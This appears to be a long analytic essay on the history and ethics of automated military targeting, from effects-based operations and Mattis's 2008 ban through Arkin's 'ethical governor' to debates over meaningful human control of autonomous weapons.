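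Van Riper explained what went wrong by distinguishing tightly coupled systems from loosely coupled ones. In a tightly coupled system, such as an air defence or railway network, people designed the connections, which stay the same long enough for a planner to find and cut them. Van Riper thought Warden and Deptula were right to plan attacks on such systems as wholes. In a loosely coupled system, such as an economy or a society, the connections are hard to see and keep changing, and the system often recovers by itself after an attack.

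He also argued that no computer could follow all the ways an action might spread through a society, since even chess allows more possible games than there are atoms in the universe. This argument is weak, because chess programs beat every human player without working through all possible games. But chess has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board, whereas an analyst who maps a foreign society has to guess at its parts and how they affect one another. A faster computer would not solve that problem.

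### Mattis's guidance

Marine General James Mattis took over Joint Forces Command in November 2007. On 14 August 2008 he ordered the command to stop using, sponsoring or exporting the terms and ideas of effects-based operations, operational net assessment and system-of-systems analysis. He explained his reasons in *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations* (2008).

Mattis's main objection was that effects-based planning required knowledge of the enemy that nobody could have. He argued that war has endless variables and an enemy with a will of his own, so "it is not scientifically possible to accurately predict the outcome of an action". He also thought the approach harmed his own forces. Headquarters that believed they could calculate effects kept demanding more information, grew larger, and gave subordinates overly detailed orders. The jargon confused officers and allies.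 He wanted to return to orders that state a purpose and let junior commanders work out how to achieve it.

Mattis still accepted that effects-based thinking had helped with targeting against "closed systems" such as power grids, road networks and railways, where planners could measure effects. He kept the analysis of nodes for targeting, and credited effects-based operations with teaching officers to judge an attack by more than the damage it did. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bastardization of Airpower* reports that a few months later he called effects-based operations a "sound approach" for taking down a power grid, but said that they had no place in "real war".

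The exception covers the engineers' models of air defences, but not the Naval War College's use of influence nets to calculate what an enemy leader would decide. On Mattis's view, then, software might reasonably choose which substations to hit to black out a district, but not which to hit to make a government negotiate.

Predictions about even a closed system need care, because the system has people in it. An engineering model can predict what a power grid will do when a substation fails, but it cannot predict what the operators will do next. Some Iraqi managers, for example, shut down their own power stations.

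### The 2006 Lebanon war as a test

Mattis's main historical example was Israel's 2006 war against Hezbollah. Israel relied heavily on air power, sent in ground troops late, and failed to win. Mattis wrote that, according to several studies, Israel failed because it had put too much faith in effects-based ideas. The US Army study he drew on most reported that some Israeli officers had come to believe that precise air attacks could immobilise an enemy with little or no need for ground forces. It also found that Israel's new doctrine was written in such complicated language that the officers who had to carry it out could not understand it.

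Henriksen (2012), in *A Misapplied and Overextended Example*, reexamined the studies Mattis had cited. One, by the Israeli scholar Avi Kober, gives nine reasons for the Israeli army's poor performance and does not single out effects-based operations. The official Israeli inquiry, the Winograd Commission, put most of the blame on leaders who had gone to war without deciding what they wanted to achieve. Henriksen considered the remaining study, by the US Army, one-sided because it hardly discussed strategy.

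Henriksen, a Norwegian air force officer, also interviewed senior Israelis. Giora Eiland, who had headed Israel's National Security Council until shortly before the war, told him that "EBO was not the problem" and that the government had decided to attack first and work out the rest later. Dan Halutz, the chief of staff during the war, said Israel had never adopted the American concept and had only developed parts of it for its own use. Halutz had his reputation to protect. Eyal Ben-Reuven, then deputy head of Israel's Northern Command, had less reason to defend him and thought he relied too much on air power, but also blamed poor leadership rather than the concept.

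If a government has not chosen an effect, nobody can plan for one, so Henriksen is right that the war was a poor test. But Halutz also told Henriksen that he had wanted to hurt Hezbollah so badly that it would "think 10 times" before doing such a thing again. That was a plan to change an enemy's behaviour by bombing, and its success depended on how the enemy reacted, which Mattis said nobody could predict. Kober's nine reasons also include a belief in false ideas about a technological revolution in warfare, and effects-based operations were closely tied to those ideas. Lebanon therefore does not prove Mattis's case or do much to clear the doctrine, and his argument about prediction would hold without the war.

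### What the airmen said in reply

Deptula argued that Mattis had banned the wrong thing. In *The Assault on EBO* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2013), he says that Joint Forces Command had turned a way of thinking into a checklist with dozens of steps, and that he had disagreed with that change at the time. He compared the ban to book burning. The article also says that many Army and Marine officers saw effects-based operations as a way for the Air Force to win money and influence at their expense, and that Mattis had opposed the concept before he took over the command.

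Two Air Force colonels, Carpenter and Andrews, made the fullest case for effects-based operations in *Effects-based Operations: Combat Proven* (2009). They argued that the approach had already worked in the Gulf War and in the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo. Mattis had written that precision strikes alone were ineffective in both wars. They replied that this was a pointless standard because no country fights with one instrument alone. They saw no conflict between effects-based operations and giving junior commanders freedom, because an order that states the wanted effect leaves those commanders to choose the means. They wanted to separate effects-based operations from the two modelling methods and let each "sink or swim on its own merits".

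This defence makes the doctrine very hard to test. A commenter quoted in Small Wars Journal's *And the EBO beat (debate) goes on* (2008) complained that supporters credited every success to effects-based operations and blamed every failure on poor execution. The complaint has some merit. If the doctrine only means asking what an attack is for, then every competent commander follows it, and a victory is no evidence that it works.

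The two sides largely agreed about the software, however. Carpenter and Andrews called the command's methods an "unworkable software engineering approach to war" and thought the promise of certainty had been a fatal flaw. Deptula called the methods over-engineered. The airmen defended human judgement about effects. A machine that picks targets by itself would need a computer model good enough to predict how an enemy country would respond, the part that the airmen, like Mattis, had rejected.

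### What learning systems change

The ban did not last in practice. The Pentagon closed Joint Forces Command in 2011, and the Air Force soon put the effects-based approach back into its main doctrine, without the software. The software has since returned in a form that needs less manual work. Experts in 2001 had to draw every arrow and supply every number by hand, whereas today's systems learn patterns from data, and language models can draft a plan from a written description of the situation.

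*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), a design for a military planning system, points to language models' potential for producing courses of action rapidly. The kind of model that took the George Mason team days to build might now take minutes. Militaries already use AI at scale for the earlier steps of targeting. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) reports that NATO declared its version of the Maven Smart System fully operational in August 2026. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that AI helped American forces strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Like the bomb damage reports of 1991, that figure measures output and does not show what the strikes did to Iran's ability or willingness to fight.

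More data helps most with closed systems. A program that has monitored an air defence network for months can learn which radars switch on together, which command post stops transmitting when a certain cable fails, and how long repairs take. These measurements could replace some of the experts' guesses in an influence net.

Patterns in data do not show what causes them. If two radars always go quiet together, the second may depend on the first, both may depend on the same power line, or their crews may take breaks at the same time. Bombing the first radar silences the second only if the second depends on it. To tell which explanation is true, an analyst has to know how the network is built, or interfere with it and see what happens. Engineers can often do one or the other with a power grid. The causes of a government's decision to surrender are harder to establish, because past cases are few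 and differ in many ways, and nobody can run the experiment.

Some recent work tries to model the enemy's choices, which the 2005 search treated as the planner's own. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) uses game theory and algorithms in which several agents play against one another. This is clearly better than assuming that the enemy will do what suits the planner. Game-playing AI has done very well at poker, where everyone knows the rules and what a win is worth. In a war, somebody has to tell the program what the enemy can do and what he wants, and a mistake in that description will affect every simulated game, however many the computer plays.

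Language models can also simulate an enemy's reactions. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) lists this and predicting the outcomes of actions among their possible uses, but warns of poor reasoning, overconfidence and a tendency to escalate. Current models reason far better than those the warning was based on, and researchers have begun to test their military planning directly, with benchmarks such as *MA-Bench* (2026). Better reasoning should produce plans that have fewer gaps and account for more of the enemy's likely responses, but it cannot supply facts missing from the intelligence, such as whether a president would accept losing the war to stay in office.

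The enemy can also change his behaviour once he notices that attacks follow radio traffic. He can send messages by courier and leave a transmitter running in an empty building. The program's data then describe his old behaviour, and the better the program has learned it, the more confidently it will pick the empty building.

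## 2006–2012: The argument for removing human emotion from targeting

While Joint Forces Command was giving up on software that predicted an enemy's decisions, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, was making a different case for letting machines choose targets. In a project that the US Army Research Office began funding in 2006, he asked whether an armed robot could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He concluded that it eventually could, partly because a robot feels no fear or anger.

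People who make this argument often mix up a claim about efficiency with one about conduct. The first is that a machine that never panics or tires would decide faster and more consistently than a person. The second is that it would commit fewer unlawful killings. Arkin separates the two in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), where he lists military gains such as faster attacks, longer endurance and immunity to chemical weapons, but says his own research is about conduct.

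The first claim can be true while the second is false. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 attacks and wrongly hit civilians in 10 of them. A machine with half that error rate that carries out 300 attacks wrongly hits civilians in 15. Consistency can also make things worse, because every copy of a faulty program has the same fault. And being calm doesn't help a machine predict how an enemy government will react, which is the hardest part of effects-based targeting.

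### Arkin's case

Arkin assumes that wars will continue and that armies will use autonomous weapons in them. He argues that soldiers often break the laws of war and that training can only partly prevent this. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he writes that modern war puts soldiers in conditions under which "no human being was ever designed to function". Even an imperfect robot would save civilian lives if it broke the law less often than soldiers would in the same situation, and Arkin thinks armies might then have a moral duty to use it.

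He gives six reasons to expect that a robot could do better:

- It does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target.
- It will eventually have better sensors than human eyes and ears.
- Its designers can leave out the emotions that cloud judgement, such as anger and fear.
- It need not fit new information to what it already expects, as people under stress tend to do.
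- It can combine information from more sources, and faster, before it fires.
- It can watch the soldiers it works with and report their misconduct, which might deter them.

The first reason is probably the strongest. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car coming fast has seconds to decide, and may shoot because waiting could kill him. A robot can wait, because if the car explodes the army loses only a machine. But the operator of a remote-controlled vehicle can wait too, since he is also out of danger. The argument therefore supports moving soldiers off the battlefield, which armies can do while still having them decide when to shoot.

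Arkin describes "numbed killing" by crews who fly drones from the other side of the world and, at that distance, feel too little about the people they kill. This is a problem for his argument for removing emotion from targeting, because it suggests that some feeling protects civilians.

He also cites evidence that many soldiers do not want to kill. In one set of interviews with 400 American infantrymen from the Second World War, only 15 percent had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, though 80 percent had the chance. Historians have since questioned whether the interviewer, S. L. A. Marshall, ever gathered such figures. If the reluctance is real, a machine without it would be a more efficient fighter. But the same reluctance presumably saves some civilians, who would lose that protection if designers removed emotion.

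### What American troops said in 2006

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers comes from the U.S. Army's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). The Army had been sending teams to Iraq to check on its soldiers' mental health, and the American commander there asked the fourth team to add questions about ethics. According to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), the team worked from 28 August to 3 October 2006 and anonymously surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines.

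The ethics questions covered attitudes to civilians, conduct, willingness to report others, and training. Five of them dealt with conduct. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, give the share of soldiers who reported each kind at least once, for this survey and the next:

| Reported conduct | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
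| Insulted or cursed civilians in their presence | 37% | 34% |
| Damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% |
| Hit or kicked a civilian unnecessarily | 6% | 6% |
| Unit "modified" the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission | 11% | 8% |
| Unit "ignored" the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission | 6% | 5% |

When asked about their attitudes, only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17 percent of each group thought all civilians should be treated as insurgents. Published figures differ on how many soldiers said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. The figure Arkin quotes implies 55 percent, while Warner and colleagues give 44 percent. About 40 percent of Marines said they would.

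Arkin's argument depends most on the finding about anger. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels. The same was true of troops who had seen a lot of combat and of those who screened positive for a mental health problem.

The survey shows that angry soldiers kick people and smash furniture more often, and it seems reasonable to suspect that they also shoot people more often. But none of the five conduct questions is about killing, so the survey provides no rate of unlawful killing to compare with a robot's.

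The percentages are also a poor guide to the whole force because the sample was not representative. Officials told the Associated Press that they had chosen the units most exposed to combat (Jelinek, 2007, *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct*). The next year's survey, the U.S. Army's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V Operation Iraqi Freedom 06-08* (2008), warns that nobody had validated the ethics questions and that local medical staff and commanders had chosen the respondents instead of selecting them at random. Troops may also not have reported the worst things they did.

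Researchers disagree about how much emotion contributes to misconduct. Soldiers who are angry or unwell have often seen the most fighting, which may itself cause the misconduct. The 2007 survey controlled for the weekly hours soldiers spent outside their bases and still found a link between mental health and misconduct. Among soldiers who screened positive for a mental health problem, 19 percent reported damaging property unnecessarily, compared with 10 percent of the rest. Warner and colleagues found that the frequency and intensity of combat predicted misconduct best, and that post-traumatic stress no longer predicted it once they controlled for combat.

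One brigade in Iraq tried training its soldiers, a much cheaper remedy than a robot. Officers showed them clips from war films such as *Platoon* and discussed the clips with them for 60 to 90 minutes. The share of surveyed soldiers who reported unnecessary damage to property fell from 13.6 percent before the training to 5.0 percent three months after it, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36 to 59 percent. There was no untrained brigade for comparison, so part of the change may have had other causes, and some soldiers may have learned which answers their officers wanted. Even so, the result counts against Arkin's view that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people to follow the law in combat "even when trained".

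The soldiers in the survey were fighting insurgents among civilians, which involved searching houses and running checkpoints. Arkin instead proposes using robots first in narrow missions in wars between states, where soldiers meet fewer civilians and have less opportunity to mistreat them. He does not propose using robots for counterinsurgency any time soon.

### The ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory built a prototype of the part that would make a robot obey the law. He called it an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The ethical governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, and can block or change the attack.

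The governor takes in the proposed attack, what the robot's sensors report about the target and its surroundings, any outside intelligence, and a list of rules. Each rule either forbids an attack or requires one. Rules from the laws of war sit in a long-term memory, and only two people acting together can change them. The rules of engagement for a particular mission sit in a short-term memory. The program turns what it knows into simple statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark", and then checks them in order:

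1. Has the robot identified the target with enough certainty? People set the threshold before the mission.
2. Does any rule forbid the attack? One is enough to stop it.
3. Does any rule require the attack? If none does, the robot does not fire.
4. Can it find a weapon and a release point that keep the civilian damage acceptable? If it can't, it does not fire.

The third check makes the governor stricter than many human forces, because an attack that is merely legal does not pass.

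For the last check, the program compares the damage with the target's military importance, rated from one to five. A one justifies no civilian damage, a two low damage, a three or four medium damage, and a five even high damage. The team called these values hypothetical. But any working version would need a similar table and someone to rate the targets, so the governor applies a judgement about proportionality that people have already turned into numbers.

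The team tried the governor on a simulated drone. In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral in a cemetery, and its attack software ordered a strike. The governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor searched for a place to drop a 500-pound bomb and allowed the strike at a spot that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

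The taxi shows a weakness in the method. The program starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and looks for the least harmful place to release it. It tries a smaller weapon only if the damage is still too high, so it did not check whether a less powerful missile would have spared the taxi. The duty of precautions requires attackers to choose weapons that keep civilian harm low, even if a more harmful weapon would cause an acceptable amount of damage. The code would be easy to fix, but this is the kind of error that goes unnoticed when a legal duty is turned into an algorithm.

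A bigger limit is that the simulation identified the enemies for the governor. The team openly assumed that future sensors would identify targets accurately and correctly estimate the certainty of each identification. The tests therefore showed that software can apply rules to a correct description of a scene, but not that a robot could produce that description. Arkin called the work "baby-steps", and told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers who submit such a project to the Pentagon get little or no feedback.

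The governor could also work on a weapon that a soldier fires. Its main job is to stop bad attacks, so an army could have it block or report a soldier's shot at a hospital. Civilians would then have two protections, because an attack would have to pass both the soldier's judgment and the software's check. Arkin's evidence about human failings supports this arrangement at least as well as it supports replacing the soldier.

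### An airliner and two friendly aircraft

On 3 July 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded the airliner climbing along a commercial route, but crew members told the captain that a fighter was descending towards them. Navy investigators thought that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data had probably contributed to the mistake. The crew expected an attack and interpreted what they saw to fit that expectation, which psychologists call "scenario fulfilment".

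Arkin's best example is the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after mistaking its climb for a descent. Software that read the altitude directly would not have made that mistake. But the crew had also picked up a military identification code, probably from a different aircraft, and the airliner had not answered their radio warnings. A machine that weighed the same evidence might have fired too. The ship's displays also gave the altitude without showing whether it was rising or falling, so a better display might have saved the airliner while leaving the decision to the crew.

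Fifteen years later, during the Iraq war, the American Patriot air-defense system misidentified two friendly aircraft as missiles. In March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew, after the system classified it as an anti-radar missile. In April another Patriot engagement killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained their crews to trust the software.

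The Patriot system could not feel fear, but it made much the same mistake as the crew of the Vincennes. Its designers built it to detect incoming missiles, and it misclassified friendly aircraft as missiles. The soldiers had the authority to question it but little time and little other information. Later experiments have directly measured this automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output too readily.

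A rule to trust the machine would have helped the crew of the Vincennes but misled the Patriot crews, and operators cannot tell in advance which situation they are in. An ethical governor would not have solved this either, because it relies on the identification it receives. A Tornado labelled as a missile with high confidence would pass its check.

### The objections

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, argued that robots could not tell civilians from fighters. Software can detect a person, but nobody has defined "civilian" precisely enough to program. A farmer may carry a rifle, and a man with only a phone may be directing mortar fire. Arkin largely agreed that robots could not yet make the distinction. He listed target identification among the "daunting problems" still to solve, along with recognising people who are wounded or trying to surrender, but he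 saw no fundamental scientific barrier to solving them.

Computer vision has improved a lot since then and now recognizes tanks and radars well. Judging what a person intends is harder because the evidence is often not visible in the image. Soldiers also misjudge intent. Sharkey's objection is strongest in the crowded places where Arkin does not yet want to send robots.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher at The New School in New York, argued that killing a person lawfully requires a human being to consider whether that killing is justified. He thought a machine cannot understand what a life is worth, so letting it decide denies the victim's dignity even if better sensors help it pick the right target. Arkin responds that if robots kill fewer civilians, it would be wrong to reject them.

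Most civilians in a war zone would probably choose the smaller risk, whether a person or a machine decides. Asaro's argument also seems to rule out ordinary artillery, since a gunner who shells a distant trench does not consider each person in it either. Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher and one of Arkin's early critics, granted in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit. He found the philosophical basis for calling such weapons evil in themselves weaker than some critics claim, but still strong enough to support a ban.

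Sparrow had objected in 2007 that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon did. He argued that the programmer may have warned that the system would sometimes make unexpected choices, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. He concluded that if a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, armies must not use such a weapon.

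Arkin replies that a robot is not a moral agent, so responsibility always falls on people, as it does with other weapons, whether they are scientists, manufacturers, politicians, commanders or soldiers. His prototype would not fire until a person had formally accepted responsibility. This works well if a commander knowingly sends out an unreliable machine, but less well if the machine passed its tests and then did something nobody foresaw. Such surprises are more likely when an order names only an effect. An officer who signs for "shut down this network" accepts responsibility before the software has chosen the targets.

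In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The report argued that emotion restrains soldiers as well as inflaming them. A soldier may spare someone out of pity or refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Dictators have fallen when their troops refused such orders, which a robot would obey.

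Arkin answered that if war is inherently human, so is atrocity. He also pointed out that Human Rights Watch had urged armies to use precision-guided bombs in cities because they spare civilians, and he thought the same reasoning should apply to robots. He called a ban premature but supported a moratorium until the weapons met international standards.

His governor can in fact refuse an order, and it would do so every time, without depending on courage or luck. But each rule in it has an on/off switch, partly so that operators can override it. A government that wanted to fire on a crowd would control those switches, and could turn off the rules more easily than it could overcome the doubts of thousands of conscripts.

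Arkin was the leading advocate of emotionless robots, but he also thought that a good one would need some substitute for remorse. His laboratory designed a companion program that simulates guilt. If the robot's attacks do more harm than the robot predicted, the guilt value rises and the program begins to disable its weapons.

### Emotion in the people who give the orders

A robot's lack of emotion affects only the part of the decision that the robot makes. People still decide to go to war, choose the objective, rate the importance of targets and set the certainty the robot needs before it fires. A government furious after an attack on its people can loosen any of these settings. The machine will apply the looser settings exactly, at every target, where a soldier might hesitate.

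Arkin quotes the scholar Hugo Slim's list of reasons why armed groups kill civilians. Some are emotional, such as revenge, and others are calculated, such as killing civilians to help win the war or to force a population to comply. Arkin writes that all of these forms of thinking are alien to artificial intelligence. That may be true of revenge, but a program that ranked targets by effect alone could make the same calculations without any emotion.

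Governments and industry have continued to make the argument since Arkin's prototype. In 2018 the United States told the UN weapons talks that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties, partly because unmanned systems have less need to fire immediately in self-defence, the first reason Arkin gave. Russia has argued at the talks that machines avoid errors caused by an operator's mental state. In 2025 Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, argued that there is nothing moral about a landmine that can't tell a school bus from a tank. His version relies on better recognition rather than the absence of fear or anger, and it compares smart weapons with dumb ones rather than with soldiers.

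No army has published a comparison of how often autonomous weapons and soldiers kill civilians unlawfully in similar combat. Making one would be hard because armies send machines and soldiers on different missions, keep the recordings secret and often do not know whom they have killed. An army could start by having the software record, without firing, what it would have done in engagements that soldiers handled, and then compare both decisions with what investigators later found.

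## 2012–2023: The demand for meaningful human control

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and the US Department of Defense published rules for building them. *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment". In April 2013, a small British group called Article 36 called for a similar-sounding standard, "meaningful human control" over each attack. Governments, lawyers and philosophers have argued ever since about what a person must know and do to meet either standard.

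Suppose a commander orders software to shut down the air defences in a valley before aircraft fly through it that night. The commander has approved an effect and an area, and the software picks the targets. It selects two radars, a command post in the basement of a telephone exchange, and an electricity substation that supplies both the radars and a hospital. Accounts of human control differ on whether a person controlled these attacks.

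### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon reissued its directive in January 2023. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) quotes an official calling the new text "a clarification, not a major change". In August 2026, the Exeter law professor Aurel Sari still cited the directive as the American definition in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The directive is internal policy, not law, so the department can change it at any time.

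The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) deals mostly with design and testing, and does not require a person to approve each strike. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. If the weapon cannot finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get input from the operator. Its controls must show trained operators what it is doing and how to switch it off. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and senior officials must approve them again before troops receive them.

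Four kinds of weapon do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or mass attacks, and that fire only at objects
- supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles by firing at objects
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers

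All four must still allow appropriate levels of judgment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive does not apply at all to mines, cyber capabilities or software that isn't part of a weapon. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive binds only the Defense Department, so it does not cover the CIA, the police or border guards.

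In the valley, the directive would therefore not cover software that shut down the network by hacking it, or a program that only recommended the four targets. Software that bombed the targets could avoid the senior review only if the network counted as a "specific target group". The directive rules out a general class such as "air defence radars" but does not specify whether a particular network qualifies.

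If the weapon does not qualify, senior officials must review it. They must review an approved weapon again if its intended targets change substantially. That rule depends on someone being able to list those targets, and a weapon that seeks an effect has no fixed list. The officials could approve an open-ended list, which would allow the weapon to bomb the substation even if nobody had ever looked at it. Or they could restrict the weapon to a few types of target, which would remove much of its freedom to choose.

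The Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 text again left "appropriate levels of human judgment" unexplained, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed opportunity. American officials have defended the flexible wording by saying that the right amount of judgment varies. A gun that shoots down missiles at sea needs less supervision than a drone over a city. That is reasonable, but it leaves the reviewing officials to decide what is appropriate, with no published standard that others could hold them to.

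### Article 36's three conditions

In 2013 the British government assured Parliament that people would always control its weapons. The advocacy group Article 36, named after the treaty article that requires states to review new weapons, asked what would count as control. A person who presses a button whenever a computer signals approves every strike but may know nothing about any of them.

The group proposed three conditions. The people who plan and carry out an attack must have enough information, including what is in the target area, why a person or system proposed this particular object as a target, and what the weapon will do there. A person must deliberately start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. Diplomats took up the phrase "meaningful human control" when UN talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, though the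 current UN draft uses different words.

The commander in the valley took a deliberate action and can be held accountable. But the commander did not know that the software would choose a substation, or that a hospital depended on it, so the first condition is not met.

Richard Moyes of Article 36 wrote in a 2016 paper, which Sari quotes, that a person must apply legal judgment to an attack "on that specific military objective at that time". He has resisted the kind of argument a defender of the order might make, that the whole night's bombing is a single attack and the commander knew enough about it as a whole. If one "attack" could cover any number of targets, a commander could be said to control a whole war by approving its start.

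### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed a very different account in 2018. They thought people could control a system without watching or steering it if its behaviour depended on their reasons in the right way. They set two conditions for such control, which they called tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to destroy a tank, and an ambulance stops beside it. The commander wants the tank destroyed but has a stronger reason to spare the ambulance. The weapon tracks those reasons if it holds its fire while the ambulance is there but would have fired otherwise. A weapon that destroys both does not track them, even though it carried out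 the order.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for what it does. The American Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 trusted their software, as the Army had trained them to, and did not know its weaknesses, so it is hard to trace the deaths to them. If an officer knew about the weaknesses and deployed the system anyway, the deaths trace to that officer. If nobody understood the weaknesses, the condition is not met. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven meant this condition to answer the worry that nobody would be responsible for what an autonomous weapon did.

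The order in the valley could pass both tests even if no one saw the list of targets. The software would have to spare the substation whenever the commander's own values, properly applied, required it, and someone would have to understand the software well enough to take responsibility for what it did.

It is hard to find out beforehand whether the weapon would act as its commander wants. Testers can park an ambulance beside a tank and see what the weapon does, but they can't stage every way of shutting down an air defence network. The commander may also never have considered how much risk to a hospital is acceptable to disable one radar, in which case there is no preference for the software to follow.

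### The Red Cross limits

In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended that states ban two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. It said other autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, for a limited time, in a limited area and on a limited scale. They should operate only where there are no civilians, and a person should supervise them and be able to switch them off in time. In *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, Article 36 welcomed the position as a significant development.

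The proposed ban on targeting people rests partly on how quickly a person's legal status can change. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a soldier who lays down a rifle to surrender and another who is about to raise one and fire. A sensor may record much the same movement for both, but the law protects only the first. The limits on other weapons follow existing practice, since armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians and with an operator watching.

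The order in the valley fails several of these tests. It limits the area and the time, but it specifies an effect rather than a type of target, and there is a hospital nearby. It might even fall under the first ban, since the commander could not predict what the weapon would hit. To satisfy the ICRC, the commander would have to restrict the weapon to radars and launchers, use it where there are no civilians, and have an operator watch it. The order would then be much like the instructions armies already give the Harpy drone, and would leave the software little to choose.

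### Why a bus is harder than a tank

The restriction to objects that are military by nature would limit effects-based targeting most. A tank or a missile launcher is built for war, so its legal status rarely changes. A hotel becomes a military objective when troops move in, and a bridge does when enemy forces are about to cross it. Either can become civilian again within hours. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily but is carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

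A machine that recognises targets by their appearance cannot distinguish the two cases, because the bus looks the same in both. The ICRC makes the same point about utility trucks, which either soldiers or fleeing families may be using. When attackers are in doubt about an object that normally serves civilians, the law requires them to presume that it is civilian.

The Harpy avoids this problem because it finds a hostile radar by its emissions, and an emitting radar is a working part of the enemy's defences. The substation sends out no comparable signal, and from the air it looks the same whether the radars are using its power or running on their own generators. Yet effects-based planners favour such targets because one bomb may shut down several radars. Under the ICRC's limit, an autonomous weapon could not attack the substation.

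That may be too strict in some cases. A program with a map of the power grid and live readings from it might identify which substation is feeding the radars at a given moment more accurately than any officer could. But it would rely on intelligence about the whole network, which a weapon's own sensors can't supply, and somebody would have to keep that intelligence up to date while the weapon was in the air.

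### What it means to select a target

The US definition of an autonomous weapon, like most others, depends on the word "select", which Sari shows people use in very different senses. In NATO's doctrine, selection is the whole process of narrowing down possible targets, from the broad classes of target set by politicians to the last check before firing. Many writers on autonomous weapons mean only the final step, in which a sensor matches an object to a stored description. Today's autonomous weapons do this final step after people have done much of the rest.

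This matters for the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, which Sari divides into four tasks: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the law permits an attack on such a target, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the right one.

Before launching a Harpy, people decide that hostile air defence radars are lawful targets, load their signatures and set how close a match must be. The drone then collects signals, compares them with those signatures and selects an individual radar. Sari's other example is a hypothetical weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognises targets by image. It would search an area for air defence vehicles and artillery, rank what it finds and track its chosen target until impact. People would still choose the target categories, but the weapon would rely on learned visual features that are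 only proxies for the legally relevant ones.

The duty to verify a target applies to the particular object attacked, so Sari concludes that nobody can complete it when they switch the weapon on, because the weapon has not yet found anything to verify. Approving an area does not solve this. In 2009, appeal judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia heard the case of Dragomir Milošević, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. They refused to treat attacks as lawful merely because of the kind of zone they had fallen in, and looked at who had been targeted in each incident.

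The ICRC holds that only people can decide whether an attack is lawful, so they must judge every strike the weapon might make before they activate it. Sari replies that people can't verify a target the machine has yet to find, so this reasoning would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim. Sari would let a machine finish the verification if it can do so well enough. Where a person could feasibly do it better, Sari argues that the duty to do everything feasible requires that person's involvement, unless the military disadvantage of the delay would far outweigh the added protection.

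The ICRC's position is more workable than this criticism suggests because of the limits it sets. If military radars are the only things in a stretch of desert that could trigger a weapon, a commander can reasonably judge them all in advance. This method doesn't work when the possible targets are as varied as those in the valley.

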